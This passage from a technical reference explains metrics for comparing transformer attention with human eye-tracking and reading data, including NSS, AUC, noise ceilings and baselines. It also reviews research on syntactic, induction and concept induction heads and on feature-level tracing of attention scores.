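$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

A term with a probability of zero in front of its logarithm counts as zero. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap, so a lower number means better agreement. Dividing the fixation times by their total of 840 ms gives shares of 0.14, 0.31, 0.18, 0.37 and 0. The divergence between these shares and the attention weights is 0.107. Word lengths, divided by their total of 24, agree even better with the attention weights, with a divergence of 0.043.

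This score is sensitive to attention sinks. Wu and colleagues used it to compare the attention of language models with that of VLMs built from them. In one pair, the average weight on the first word of a sentence fell from 0.791 in the language model to 0.146 in the VLM. They removed the first word before comparing because the divergence would otherwise have mostly measured the sink.

### Comparing maps with fixations

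For images, researchers often ask how strongly the model's map marks the places where people looked. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages it over the fixated locations:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A(x_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$A(x_i)$ is the map's value at fixated location $x_i$, $N$ is the number of fixated locations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation. A score of 0 is chance level. A score of 1 means that the map's values where people looked were, on average, one standard deviation above its mean.

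For example, an image cut into a row of five patches might have attention weights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.20 and their standard deviation is 0.158. If a person fixates the third and fourth patches, whose rescaled values are 1.90 and 0, the normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average of those two values, 0.95.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fixated location has a higher value than a randomly chosen location without a fixation, with ties counting one half. Both fixated patches in the example have higher values than the other three, so the AUC is 1.0. AUC uses only the order of the values, so a map can keep a perfect AUC while spreading a good deal of weight over places where nobody looked. This would lower its NSS.

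People look at the centre of pictures more than at the edges, whatever the pictures show. Shuffled AUC accounts for this by drawing the comparison locations from fixations on other images. Suppose people looking at other images fixated patches 2, 3, 3 and 4. The third patch ranks above two of these and ties with two, so it scores 3 out of 4. The fourth ranks above one, ties with one and ranks below two, so it scores 1.5 out of 4. The shuffled AUC is therefore 4.5 out of 8, or 0.56, down from a perfect 1 and close to the chance level of 0.5.

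Bylinskii and colleagues compared several reference maps on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. "Infinite observers" is their estimate of the score that a map made from unlimited viewers' data would get.

| Map | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite observers | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| One other person's fixations | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centre prior | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
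| Fixations from another image | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The centre prior predicts gaze only from where people usually look, without seeing the picture. By AUC, it is nearly as good as another person. Kewenig and colleagues describe NSS as controlling for centre bias, but the centre prior's score of 0.92 shows that it doesn't. (They also report information gain, which does measure improvement over a centre baseline.)

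Shuffled AUC has the opposite fault, because it penalises a model for correctly predicting that people look at the centre. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) leaves it out for this reason, noting that some of the centre bias comes from where the first fixation falls and how eyes tend to move. Whether to discount the centre depends on the question, since centre bias is part of the behaviour in a study that predicts eye movements but a confound in one that tests whether a model attends to meaningful content.

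All of these scores also depend on smoothing. Researchers usually blur fixations into a continuous map, partly to allow for the eye tracker's error. Christian and colleagues tried 11 amounts of blur on their models' maps. At the best amount, agreement rose by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human reference score, although the order of the models stayed the same. Two studies that use different amounts of blur can therefore report different agreement for identical attention.

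### Scores that involve fitting

A model has many heads, and human behaviour might match a combination of them better than any one. Ridge regression finds such a combination. For each item $i$, it predicts a human measurement $y_i$ from a row of attention weights $x_i$ by choosing coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-x_i\beta)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a regression with many predictors can easily fit noise in the data.

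In the study by Wu and colleagues, an item is a pair of words in which the second word comes earlier in the sentence. The predictors are the weights from every head in one layer, and the target is either the number of jumps back between the two words or the fMRI response that followed. There were 7,421 such pairs from five articles. They fitted the regression on four articles and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each article had served as the test. They also chose the layer and $\lambda$ without using the test article. For eye movements, the score was

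$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for an item outside the fitting data and $\bar y$ is the average measurement. A score of 0 means that the regression did no better than always guessing the average, and the score can be negative. Holding out entire articles is important because sentences from one article share vocabulary and subject matter.

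A good ridge regression score here shows that the attention weights contain information about human behaviour, even if the model's attention doesn't look human. The coefficients can be negative, so a head that reliably attends to the words people don't go back to is as useful as one that attends to the words they do. The model itself may not use the combination of weights that the regression finds.

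A further method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares patterns of similarity. Take three items: "cup", "mug" and "dog". For a model, we compute how different each pair of items is, commonly as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors:

$$D_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(v_i,v_j)$$

We measure how much each pair of items differs in the model and in people's brain responses or ratings, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists of differences. If the differences for cup–mug, cup–dog and mug–dog are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 in the model and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in the human data, the score is 1 because both lists rank the pairs in the same order. With several participants, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* compares the model with each person separately and averages the results.

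RSA needs no fitting and can compare things that share no units, such as vectors and blood oxygen levels. Researchers usually apply it to a model's hidden vectors, as Wu et al. and Kewenig et al. did. A high RSA score then shows that the model groups items as people do, but not whether its attention weights mark what people find important.

### Human ceilings

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so a model usually can't get a perfect score. A human ceiling, often called a noise ceiling, estimates the best score a model could get. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* defines it as the score of the true model, the one that generated the data. Researchers commonly report a model's score as a percentage of the ceiling, but they differ in how they calculate both the percentage and the ceiling.

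We recalculated the ratios below from the published correlations. FLAVA, BLIP and CLIP are vision-language models. The last row shows Christian and colleagues' best trained model in the description task.

| Comparison | Model's $r$ | Ceiling | Ratio | Ratio squared | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kewenig, gaze, BLIP with text | 0.27 | 0.32 | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| Kewenig, gaze, CLIP | 0.233 | 0.32 | 73% | 53% | 52% |
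| Kewenig, gaze, BLIP without text | 0.142 | 0.21 | 68% | 46% | 45% |
| Kewenig, ratings, FLAVA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 72% | 52% | 72% |
| Christian, gaze, best trained model | 0.222 | 0.248 | 90% | 80% | 89% |

Kewenig and colleagues evidently squared the ratio for gaze but not for ratings, though they describe both results as shares of variance. The two percentages, 70% and 72%, look almost equal. Treated alike, they are 84% and 72%, or 71% and 52%. Christian and colleagues did not square, so their 89% is not comparable with the 70% for BLIP. (They get 89% and not 90% because they convert correlations to Fisher's $z$, a scale better suited to averaging, before dividing.)

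Squaring the ratio of a model's correlation to the ceiling correlation is correct if the claim is about variance. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, so a model that reaches half of the ceiling correlation explains a quarter of the variance that a model could explain. The unsquared ratio is also legitimate if the text calls it a share of the correlation.

A more serious problem with the ratings is that Kewenig and colleagues calculated the model's score and its ceiling differently. They got the ceiling of 0.58 by correlating each person's ratings with the mean of the other 199 people's ratings and averaging the results. The model's score of 0.42 is a correlation with the mean ratings of the whole group. An average over 200 people contains far less noise than one person's ratings, so a high correlation was easier for the model to reach than for the individuals used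 to set the ceiling.

We can estimate a matching ceiling by assuming that each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with independent noise. A correlation of 0.58 between one person and the mean of 199 others then implies that the shared opinion would correlate with the group mean at about 0.995. Under this assumption, which is again this reference's own, FLAVA reaches 42% of the ceiling instead of 72%, which corresponds to 18% of the explainable variance. When Kewenig and colleagues predicted individual ratings of held-out clips, the same model explained 7.6% of the total variance.

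For scores against a group average, researchers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the group. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* does this 100 times, correlating the averages of two random halves and then correcting for the smaller size of each half:

$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the halves. The fraction estimates the reliability of the whole group's average, and its square root gives the ceiling. If $r$ is 0.80, the fraction is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94.

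A study that scores its model against individuals can reasonably compare each person with the average of the others, as *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* does for fMRI data. This gives a lower bound on the best score a model could reach, because the average of the others still contains some noise. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds an upper bound, which is the score of the pattern that best fits all the participants.

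The gaze ceilings of 0.32 and 0.248 are average correlations between pairs of individuals, unlike either of these, so both people's data add noise to each correlation. A model that predicted the shared pattern perfectly would add no noise of its own and could score above these ceilings. If two people's gaze patterns correlate at $c$ and differ from the shared pattern only by independent noise, the shared pattern correlates with each of them at $\sqrt c$. This gives ceilings of about 0.57 for Kewenig and colleagues and 0.50 for Christian and colleagues. BLIP would reach 48% of the first and Christian and colleagues' model 45% of the second.

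These figures are rough, because the formula holds only approximately for rank correlations and people's gaze differs for reasons other than noise, but the direction of the error is clear. In the table from Bylinskii and colleagues, unlimited observers reach an NSS of 3.29, about twice the 1.65 of a single person. A model at 89% of a pairwise ceiling predicts one person's gaze nearly as well as another person would, but may still be far from the best possible prediction.

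### Baselines

A ceiling shows how much agreement is possible, but a model can come close to it without using meaning. A comparison therefore also needs baselines that contain no information about meaning. The obvious ones are word length, word frequency and position in the sentence for reading, and the centre prior for images.

One way to remove a baseline $z$ from the agreement between a model $x$ and people $y$ is partial correlation:

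$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the agreement we would expect merely because attention and the human measure both resemble the baseline. In "Her brother then repaired it", attention correlates at 0.6 with both fixation time and word length, and length correlates at 1.0 with fixation time, so the numerator is $0.6-0.6\times1.0=0$. The denominator is also zero because length fully accounts for the ranking of fixation times, so the partial correlation is undefined.

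Christian and colleagues provide unusually thorough baselines for gaze. They trained four captioning models, pairing each of two image encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two text generators, a transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent network). Their centre prior for each picture was the average of all participants' fixation maps on the other 199 pictures. The table gives agreement as a percentage of the pairwise human ceiling, before and after partialling out the centre prior. They recalculated the ceiling in the same way, which lowered it from 0.248 to 0.203 for describing the scene and from 0.272 to 0.237 for the social task, which was to describe what a person was attending to.

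| Map | Scene, raw | Scene, without centre | Social, raw | Social, without centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| ViT and LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| CNN and transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| ViT and transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo 7B-D, a large VLM | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, a large VLM | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |
| Centre prior | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
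| GBVS, a formula for visual contrast | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Edges | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Outlines of people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |

When people described the scene, the centre prior reached 94% of the ceiling, more than any of the four trained models. Partialling out the centre prior cut the best trained model from 89% to 54%, below the ViT with an LSTM, because that model's maps correlated with the centre prior at 0.55. GBVS lost even more because its maps were almost the same as the centre prior (a correlation of 0.93).

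All four trained models still agreed with people more than chance, so their attention contained information about the particular picture. But that information need not be about meaning. In the scene task, a map of edges kept 66% of the ceiling, more than any of the four models. In the social task, the outlines of the people scored highest both before and after the correction. The outlines come from human annotations, so this baseline contains some meaning, but it only shows where the people are.

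Partial correlation can also overcorrect for center bias. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the frame, so a model that attends to the middle may be attending to the subject. Partial correlation attributes all of that overlap to the center baseline. The raw score probably overstates agreement about content and the partial score may understate it, which is a good reason to report both.

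Of the six models, Molmo did best after the correction, with 89% in the scene task and 78% in the social task. Its maps also had the highest correlation with the edge map, at 0.46. The correction removes only the centre, so researchers would also have to partial out the edge map to find out how much of Molmo's score depends on edges.

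## Attention heads that follow relations between words

Researchers have found attention heads whose largest weights follow some of the grammatical links that linguists annotate. In "The gardener watered the roses", for example, a head that links direct objects to their verbs attends from "roses" to "watered". But a head's weights can match these links because of word order alone, and the match doesn't show what the head does with the linked word.

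### Scoring heads against parsed text

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of the 144 heads in BERT's smaller version as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, ignoring the special tokens that act as sinks. They checked these predictions against *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated for grammar, testing each relation in both directions, such as from object to verb and from verb to object.

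A head could do well on this test without following grammar. English adjectives usually come just before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word would find most of the right nouns. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at a set distance, using the best distance for each relation. Suppose the test contains four objects, in "sold cars", "sold the car", "washed the car" and "washed the old car". The verb is two words before the object in two of them, so a rule that always goes back two words scores 50%. A head that scores 55% has learned very little beyond that rule.

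| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to verb | "roses" to "watered" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | "were" to "watered" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Article to noun | "the" to "roses" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Preposition to its object | "by" to "gate" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to verb | "gardener" to "watered" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Adjective to noun | "red" to "roses" | 75.6 | 68.3 |
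| Particle to verb | "up" to "gave" | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| First noun of a compound to second | "garden" to "gate" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The heads for objects, passives, articles and prepositions clearly beat the baseline. The head for compounds doesn't, since picking the next word works just as well. Judged by accuracy alone, the head for compounds (70.4%) would look better than the head for subjects (58.5%), but only the head for subjects improves on word order. The result for particles is less obvious because picking the previous word already gets 91.4%. Still, the head avoids about nine-tenths of that rule's errors.

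A fixed offset is still a weak baseline because it uses only distance. A head could beat it with a rule such as "attend to the nearest verb on the left", which requires telling verbs from other words but no analysis of the sentence. The head for objects beats the baseline by 47 points, so it must use more than distance, but this doesn't show that it represents anything like a linguist's idea of a direct object.

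Clark and colleagues used stronger baselines for coreference, the relation between a pronoun or noun phrase and an earlier phrase for the same thing. Although BERT was not trained on coreference, one of its heads picked a correct earlier phrase 65% of the time. Picking the nearest phrase scored 27%, and picking the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%. A small set of hand-written rules, which also checked number and gender, did slightly better than the head, at 69%. On pronouns alone, the head scored 64% and the rules 70%.

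In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues repeated the test on the larger BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model trained longer on more text. Both have 384 heads. They used different annotated sentences, counted a link in either direction as correct, and added a BERT with random weights as a second baseline. For verbs and objects, BERT's best head scored 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for the fixed offset and 12.9% for the random model. RoBERTa's best head scored only 69.3%, so heads in similar models can differ considerably. For adjectives, BERT's advantage over the fixed offset was again small, at 84.0% to 78.7%.

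Htut and colleagues also asked whether any one head could parse a whole sentence. For each head, they searched for the tree with the highest total attention weight that connects all the words. The best trees matched the annotation only slightly better than a chain that links every word to the next. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because the tree search started from the correct root of the sentence and the chain did not. They concluded that some heads specialise in particular relations but none is a general parser.

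Grammatical information may be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine all of BERT's heads, weighting each head according to the two words being compared. It found the word that another word depends on 77% of the time, far more often than it did with maps from a BERT with mostly random weights. Together, the maps therefore contain a lot of syntactic information. But as with the ridge regression described earlier, the model may never combine heads the way the classifier does.

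### Pruning the other heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested whether transformers that translate from English depend on heads that follow grammar. If they do, a model should translate worse without those heads and fairly well without the rest. Each encoder had 48 heads. The researchers called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if, on a grammatical relation, it beat by at least 10% a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed offset. In an English–Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to objects scored 78%, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for linking verbs to adverbs scored 48% against 46%, so it didn't qualify as syntactic. An automatic parser supplied the reference answers, so some of them were wrong.

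One important head in the first layer responded to rare words rather than to any relation between words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it attended to the rarest word in a sentence 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of common words. Readers also look longer at rare words, so a head like this could agree well with fixation times simply because it responds to rarity.

Voita and colleagues removed heads by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and continuing training with a penalty for every open gate. They held the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the missing heads. The English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU after 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 with four heads left. Positional and syntactic heads were removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had at least one for every role the researchers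 had identified.

This is better evidence than a parsing score because it comes from changing the model. But the encoder kept learning while heads were removed, and some positional heads began to follow grammar as well. The experiment therefore shows that a translation model can work with ten encoder heads after adapting to the removal of the others, but it's less clear how much the original model depended on each head. The survival of positional heads also suggests that attending to a neighbouring word, which requires no grasp of meaning, matters to translation alongside grammar.

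*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, the number of heads necessary after training is roughly the number of hidden features in the data, and the others can be removed with little loss. If real models behave similarly, many of the heads in an averaged heatmap may be unnecessary.

### Induction heads

A parsing score uses only the attention weights, but how a head uses the word it attends to also depends on its value and output matrices. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026), a review of 191 studies, draws a related distinction between studies that probe attention for linguistic knowledge and studies that intervene in the model to find out what attention does.

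Induction heads are the best-known heads that researchers define by what they do. They continue a sequence that has occurred before. Take the nonsense words "dax blick tove dax", each a single token. An induction head makes "blick" more likely to come next, in four steps:

1. In an early layer, a different head at "blick" attends to the token just before it. The vector at "blick" now contains the information that "dax" came before.
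2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "dax" that matches the keys of tokens that followed an earlier "dax".
3. Only "blick" has such a key. If its score is 5 and the other three tokens score 0, it gets a weight of 0.98.
4. The head's value and output matrices turn the vector at "blick" into a higher score for "blick" as the next token.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. This works even on nonsense, so it doesn't require meaning, but in ordinary text it can produce attention maps that look meaningful. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" will attend to "Sally". A reader of the heatmap might conclude that the head links titles to names, when it may only be repeating what followed "Aunt" last time. *In-context Learning and Induction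 Heads* (2022) connected these heads with a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later, which made them a standard example in research on attention.

### Semantic induction heads

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that do more than copy. A semantic induction head attends to one word of a related pair and raises the score of the other. For example, it might attend to "car" and make "wheel" more likely. They searched the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B, a small open model, using scientific abstracts annotated with relations such as "part of", "used for" and "kind of".

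The search had two stages. A head qualified for a pair only if it gave its largest weight to the first word, and that weight was more than 2.2 times the next largest. Ren and colleagues then calculated which earlier words the head's output would make more likely than average, and what share of the total increase went to the second word of the pair:

$$a=\frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the increase for word $k$, with decreases counted as zero. If a head attending to "car" raises "wheel" by 0.03, "road" by 0.05 and "driver" by 0.02, its relation index for "wheel" is 0.3. The best heads reached about this value for subjects and objects. When Ren and colleagues replaced the second word with an arbitrary one, the index stayed below 0.1.

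Each of the seven semantic relations appeared in about 5 to 15 heads. Ren and colleagues got these results after replacing technical terms with single capital letters, so that a long term became one token, and deleting the most frequent function words. The input was therefore no longer normal text. The calculation also projects a head's output directly onto the vocabulary, so it doesn't account for how later layers process that output.

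Ren and colleagues trained a second model and saw that some heads' relation indexes rose at about the time the model began to infer rules from examples in its prompt. From this they inferred that semantic induction heads play a crucial part in that ability. The only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time, and many other things change during that stage of training. The researchers did not test the inference by removing the heads.

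### Concept induction heads

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides the test that Ren and colleagues lacked, though for a somewhat different kind of head. Copying a word one token at a time doesn't help translate it, because the translation may have a different number of tokens. Feucht and colleagues suspected that some heads copy a whole word's meaning at once, and they examined four open models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

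Feucht and colleagues found the heads by patching, which means taking part of a model's activity on one text and inserting it while the model processes another. One text might contain random tokens followed by "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens repeat, so the model can predict that "waxwing" comes next. A corrupted version replaces the whole first half, including "waxwing", with different tokens, so nothing in the text indicates that "waxwing" comes next. They took one head's output at the last random token of the intact text, inserted it at the same position in the corrupted text, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" two tokens later.

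The token right after that position is "w". A head that copies only the next token would raise "w" but not "ax", so a head that raises "ax" probably carries the whole word. Some heads also raised later tokens when the sequence was random, but their largest effects were at least three times smaller. Ordinary induction heads, found by a similar test on random tokens, were mostly different heads.

In Llama-2-7B, heads that copied tokens tended to attend to the next token to copy, while heads that copied concepts tended to attend to the last token of the word, where the model has already seen the whole word. The correlation between a head's effect on copying and its attention to these tokens was 0.63 for token heads and 0.44 for concept heads. Feucht and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the length of the value vectors to limit the influence of attention sinks.

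Researchers tested what Llama-2-7B used its concept and token induction heads for by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from unrelated documents. The model had to continue a list of words that corresponded to an earlier list of ten, for example as translations or exact copies. Without concept induction heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without token induction heads, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It could copy English words with either type of head disabled, as we would expect if it can use either type to copy them.

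When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased it instead. They compare this with deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury can leave someone reading "canary" aloud as "parrot". The symptoms are strikingly similar, but that isn't evidence that the brain uses anything like attention heads. The separation between copying words and copying meaning was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and weaker for single-token words.

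In another test, they took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", which is strong evidence that these heads carry a meaning that doesn't depend on language. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the meaning. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compares function-vector heads with human brain recordings.

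| Kind of head | Attends to | Makes more likely | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction | the next token to copy | that token | nonsense copying fails |
| Semantic induction | one word of a related pair | the other word | not tested by Ren and colleagues |
| Concept induction | the last token of a word | the word, or its equivalent in another language | translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer |

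Concept induction heads come closest to handling meaning as people would recognise it. This would be hard to see in a heatmap, because the bright cell may lie over a word fragment such as "wing".

### Heads without a single label

A single head can pass several tests, so a label such as "the direct object head" may describe only part of what it does. In Clark and colleagues' tests, one BERT head was the best for adjectives, compounds and two kinds of auxiliary verb. In Llama-2-7B, the third-strongest head for copying tokens also attended to the ends of words. The strongest concept-copying head in both Llama models was also the strongest function-vector head, although patching the two groups of heads had different effects.

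Several heads can also follow the same relation. Ren and colleagues describe the mapping between relations and heads as many-to-many, and take this as a sign that categories people keep apart may overlap in the model. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an artificial replacement for an attention layer in which each unit of information has its own mix of several heads' attention patterns. If information travels through such combinations, no single head has a complete function.

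This also makes removal experiments harder to interpret. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work in which a head's effect depended on the context and on other heads. Another head may also take over when one is removed. So if removing a single head has no effect, that doesn't prove the head did nothing.

Even when a head has one consistent pattern, the pattern doesn't reveal its cause. The weight on "Sally" in the story could be large because "Aunt" came before it, because it's a name, or because it's the name of an aunt. All three causes would produce the same heatmap for this story but different behaviour in other texts.

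### Tracing attention through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, try to recover the cause. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method begins with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a token's vector down into features. Each feature is a direction that is active on some recognisable kind of text, such as first names. Because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

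$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(f_i^{T}W_{QK}f_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_i$ is a feature at the attending token and $a_i$ is its strength, while $f_j$ and $b_j$ are the feature and strength at the attended token. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A score of 4 might consist of 2.5 from one pair of features, 1 from another and 0.5 that the method can't explain. To find which heads matter, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to passing a feature from one token to another.

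The researchers gave Haiku a text much like the one above, which mentioned Aunt Sally and ended in "Aunt". The heads that attended to "Sally" responded partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" in the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads to get this effect when they froze the attention of all the others, which supports their suspicion that later heads normally compensate. Induction in a large model therefore involves some meaning as well as the token matching in the four steps.

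The clearest example of why a heatmap isn't enough comes from questions about a banana's colour. Haiku answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. A heatmap would show a link between colour and fruit in both cases, although the links have opposite effects. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check whether sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 were right.

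These interventions make the explanations more credible than labels based on attention patterns alone. But the method explains a token's attention score, while its attention weight also depends on the scores of every other token. A head might attend to "Sally" largely because something lowers the scores of the alternatives, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. The published analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt leaves out the effect of word position. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to a feature for "correct answer", but unexplained error terms kept the researchers from fully tracing how the model had identified the correct answer. They also warn that a head's label may not hold for prompts other than the one they studied. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model whose weights are not public.

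Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, apply a simpler approach to two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They choose a feature in advance, such as the category "fruit", and collect pairs of queries and keys that match on it and pairs that don't, keeping other features the same. Then they subtract one average product from the other:

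$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[qk^{T}\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[qk^{T}\mid\text{no match}]$$

The remainder identifies the directions in the head's queries and keys that respond to the chosen feature. The researchers first checked this on a small artificial head that had to find the right item among 16 using two features. Swapping two items' keys along the directions for both features moved all of the attention from one item to the other, while swapping along random directions moved much less. In the language models, they found such directions in heads that pick out list items of a requested category. They also found directions for features that record which things in a text belong together. They can also calculate how much of an attention score these features account for.

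This method depends on people guessing the right features. It can show that a head responds to "fruit", but a cause nobody thought of stays in the unexplained part of the score. Lee and colleagues also found that the method failed to recover two features correctly when their artificial head had too few dimensions for both and packed them into shared directions. They do not determine how often this happens in real models.

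## Attention in text models and human reading

Attention heads can follow grammar without giving much weight to the words that readers look at longer. Researchers compare attention with human reading by running a model on sentences that people have read while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The best attention scores match reading times fairly well, but word frequencies do too.

### Attention and fixation times

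*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compares gaze recordings of 12 native English speakers with word scores from BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find a relation between the people or things mentioned. The researchers averaged the total time participants spent on each word and correlated these averages with the models' scores.

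They took the scores either from the last layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, or from attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. They also tested some predictors that don't come from a pretrained transformer. E-Z Reader is a cognitive model that simulates reading times from each word's predictability and a set of rules about eye movements. The frequency baseline gives rarer words higher scores. The table shows Spearman correlations with human reading times.

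| Source of the word scores | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer's weights | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BERT, flow from the first layer | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, flow from the last layer | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| T5, flow from the last layer | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Small convolutional network trained on the task | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.51 |
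| Word frequency | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The improvement from 0.14 to 0.62 may be due to using an early layer, with flow adding almost nothing. The raw weights in the table come from the last layer. Flow from the first layer does as well as flow through all twelve, even though it crosses only one layer and is therefore little more than that layer's own weights. Brandl and colleagues concluded instead that attention has to be traced through the layers before it resembles human reading.

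The model computes first-layer attention weights before it mixes information between positions, so they can depend on which words occur and where, but not on any representation of the sentence as a whole. A correlation of 0.62 with reading times evidently doesn't require such a representation, which matters for any claim about attention and meaning.

Word frequency, an even simpler predictor, did slightly but significantly better than BERT's attention flow on film reviews. On Wikipedia, BERT's flow did much better than frequency and significantly better than the E-Z Reader. To measure what attention adds to frequency, we would need the correlation between the two, which Brandl and colleagues don't report. If it were 0.7 (an invented figure), the partial correlation between BERT's flow and reading time, controlling for frequency, would be 0.29 for film reviews and 0.42 for Wikipedia.

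The correlations are also weaker within a single class of words. On film reviews, attention flow correlated with reading time at only 0.16 for nouns and verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Much of the overall agreement must therefore come from differences between classes, such as readers spending longer on nouns than on "the". Flow predicts poorly which nouns in a review readers will look at longest. The E-Z Reader was more consistent across classes and did better on words that are hard to predict from the preceding words.

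Training BERT further on sentiment or relations barely changed its correlations with human reading times. The participants had read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences both with a task and without one. BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with their ordinary reading and 0.62 with their task reading, while the two sets of human reading times correlated at 0.72. So attention flow matched ordinary reading almost as well as the same people's task reading did, but it didn't reflect how their reading changed when they had a task.

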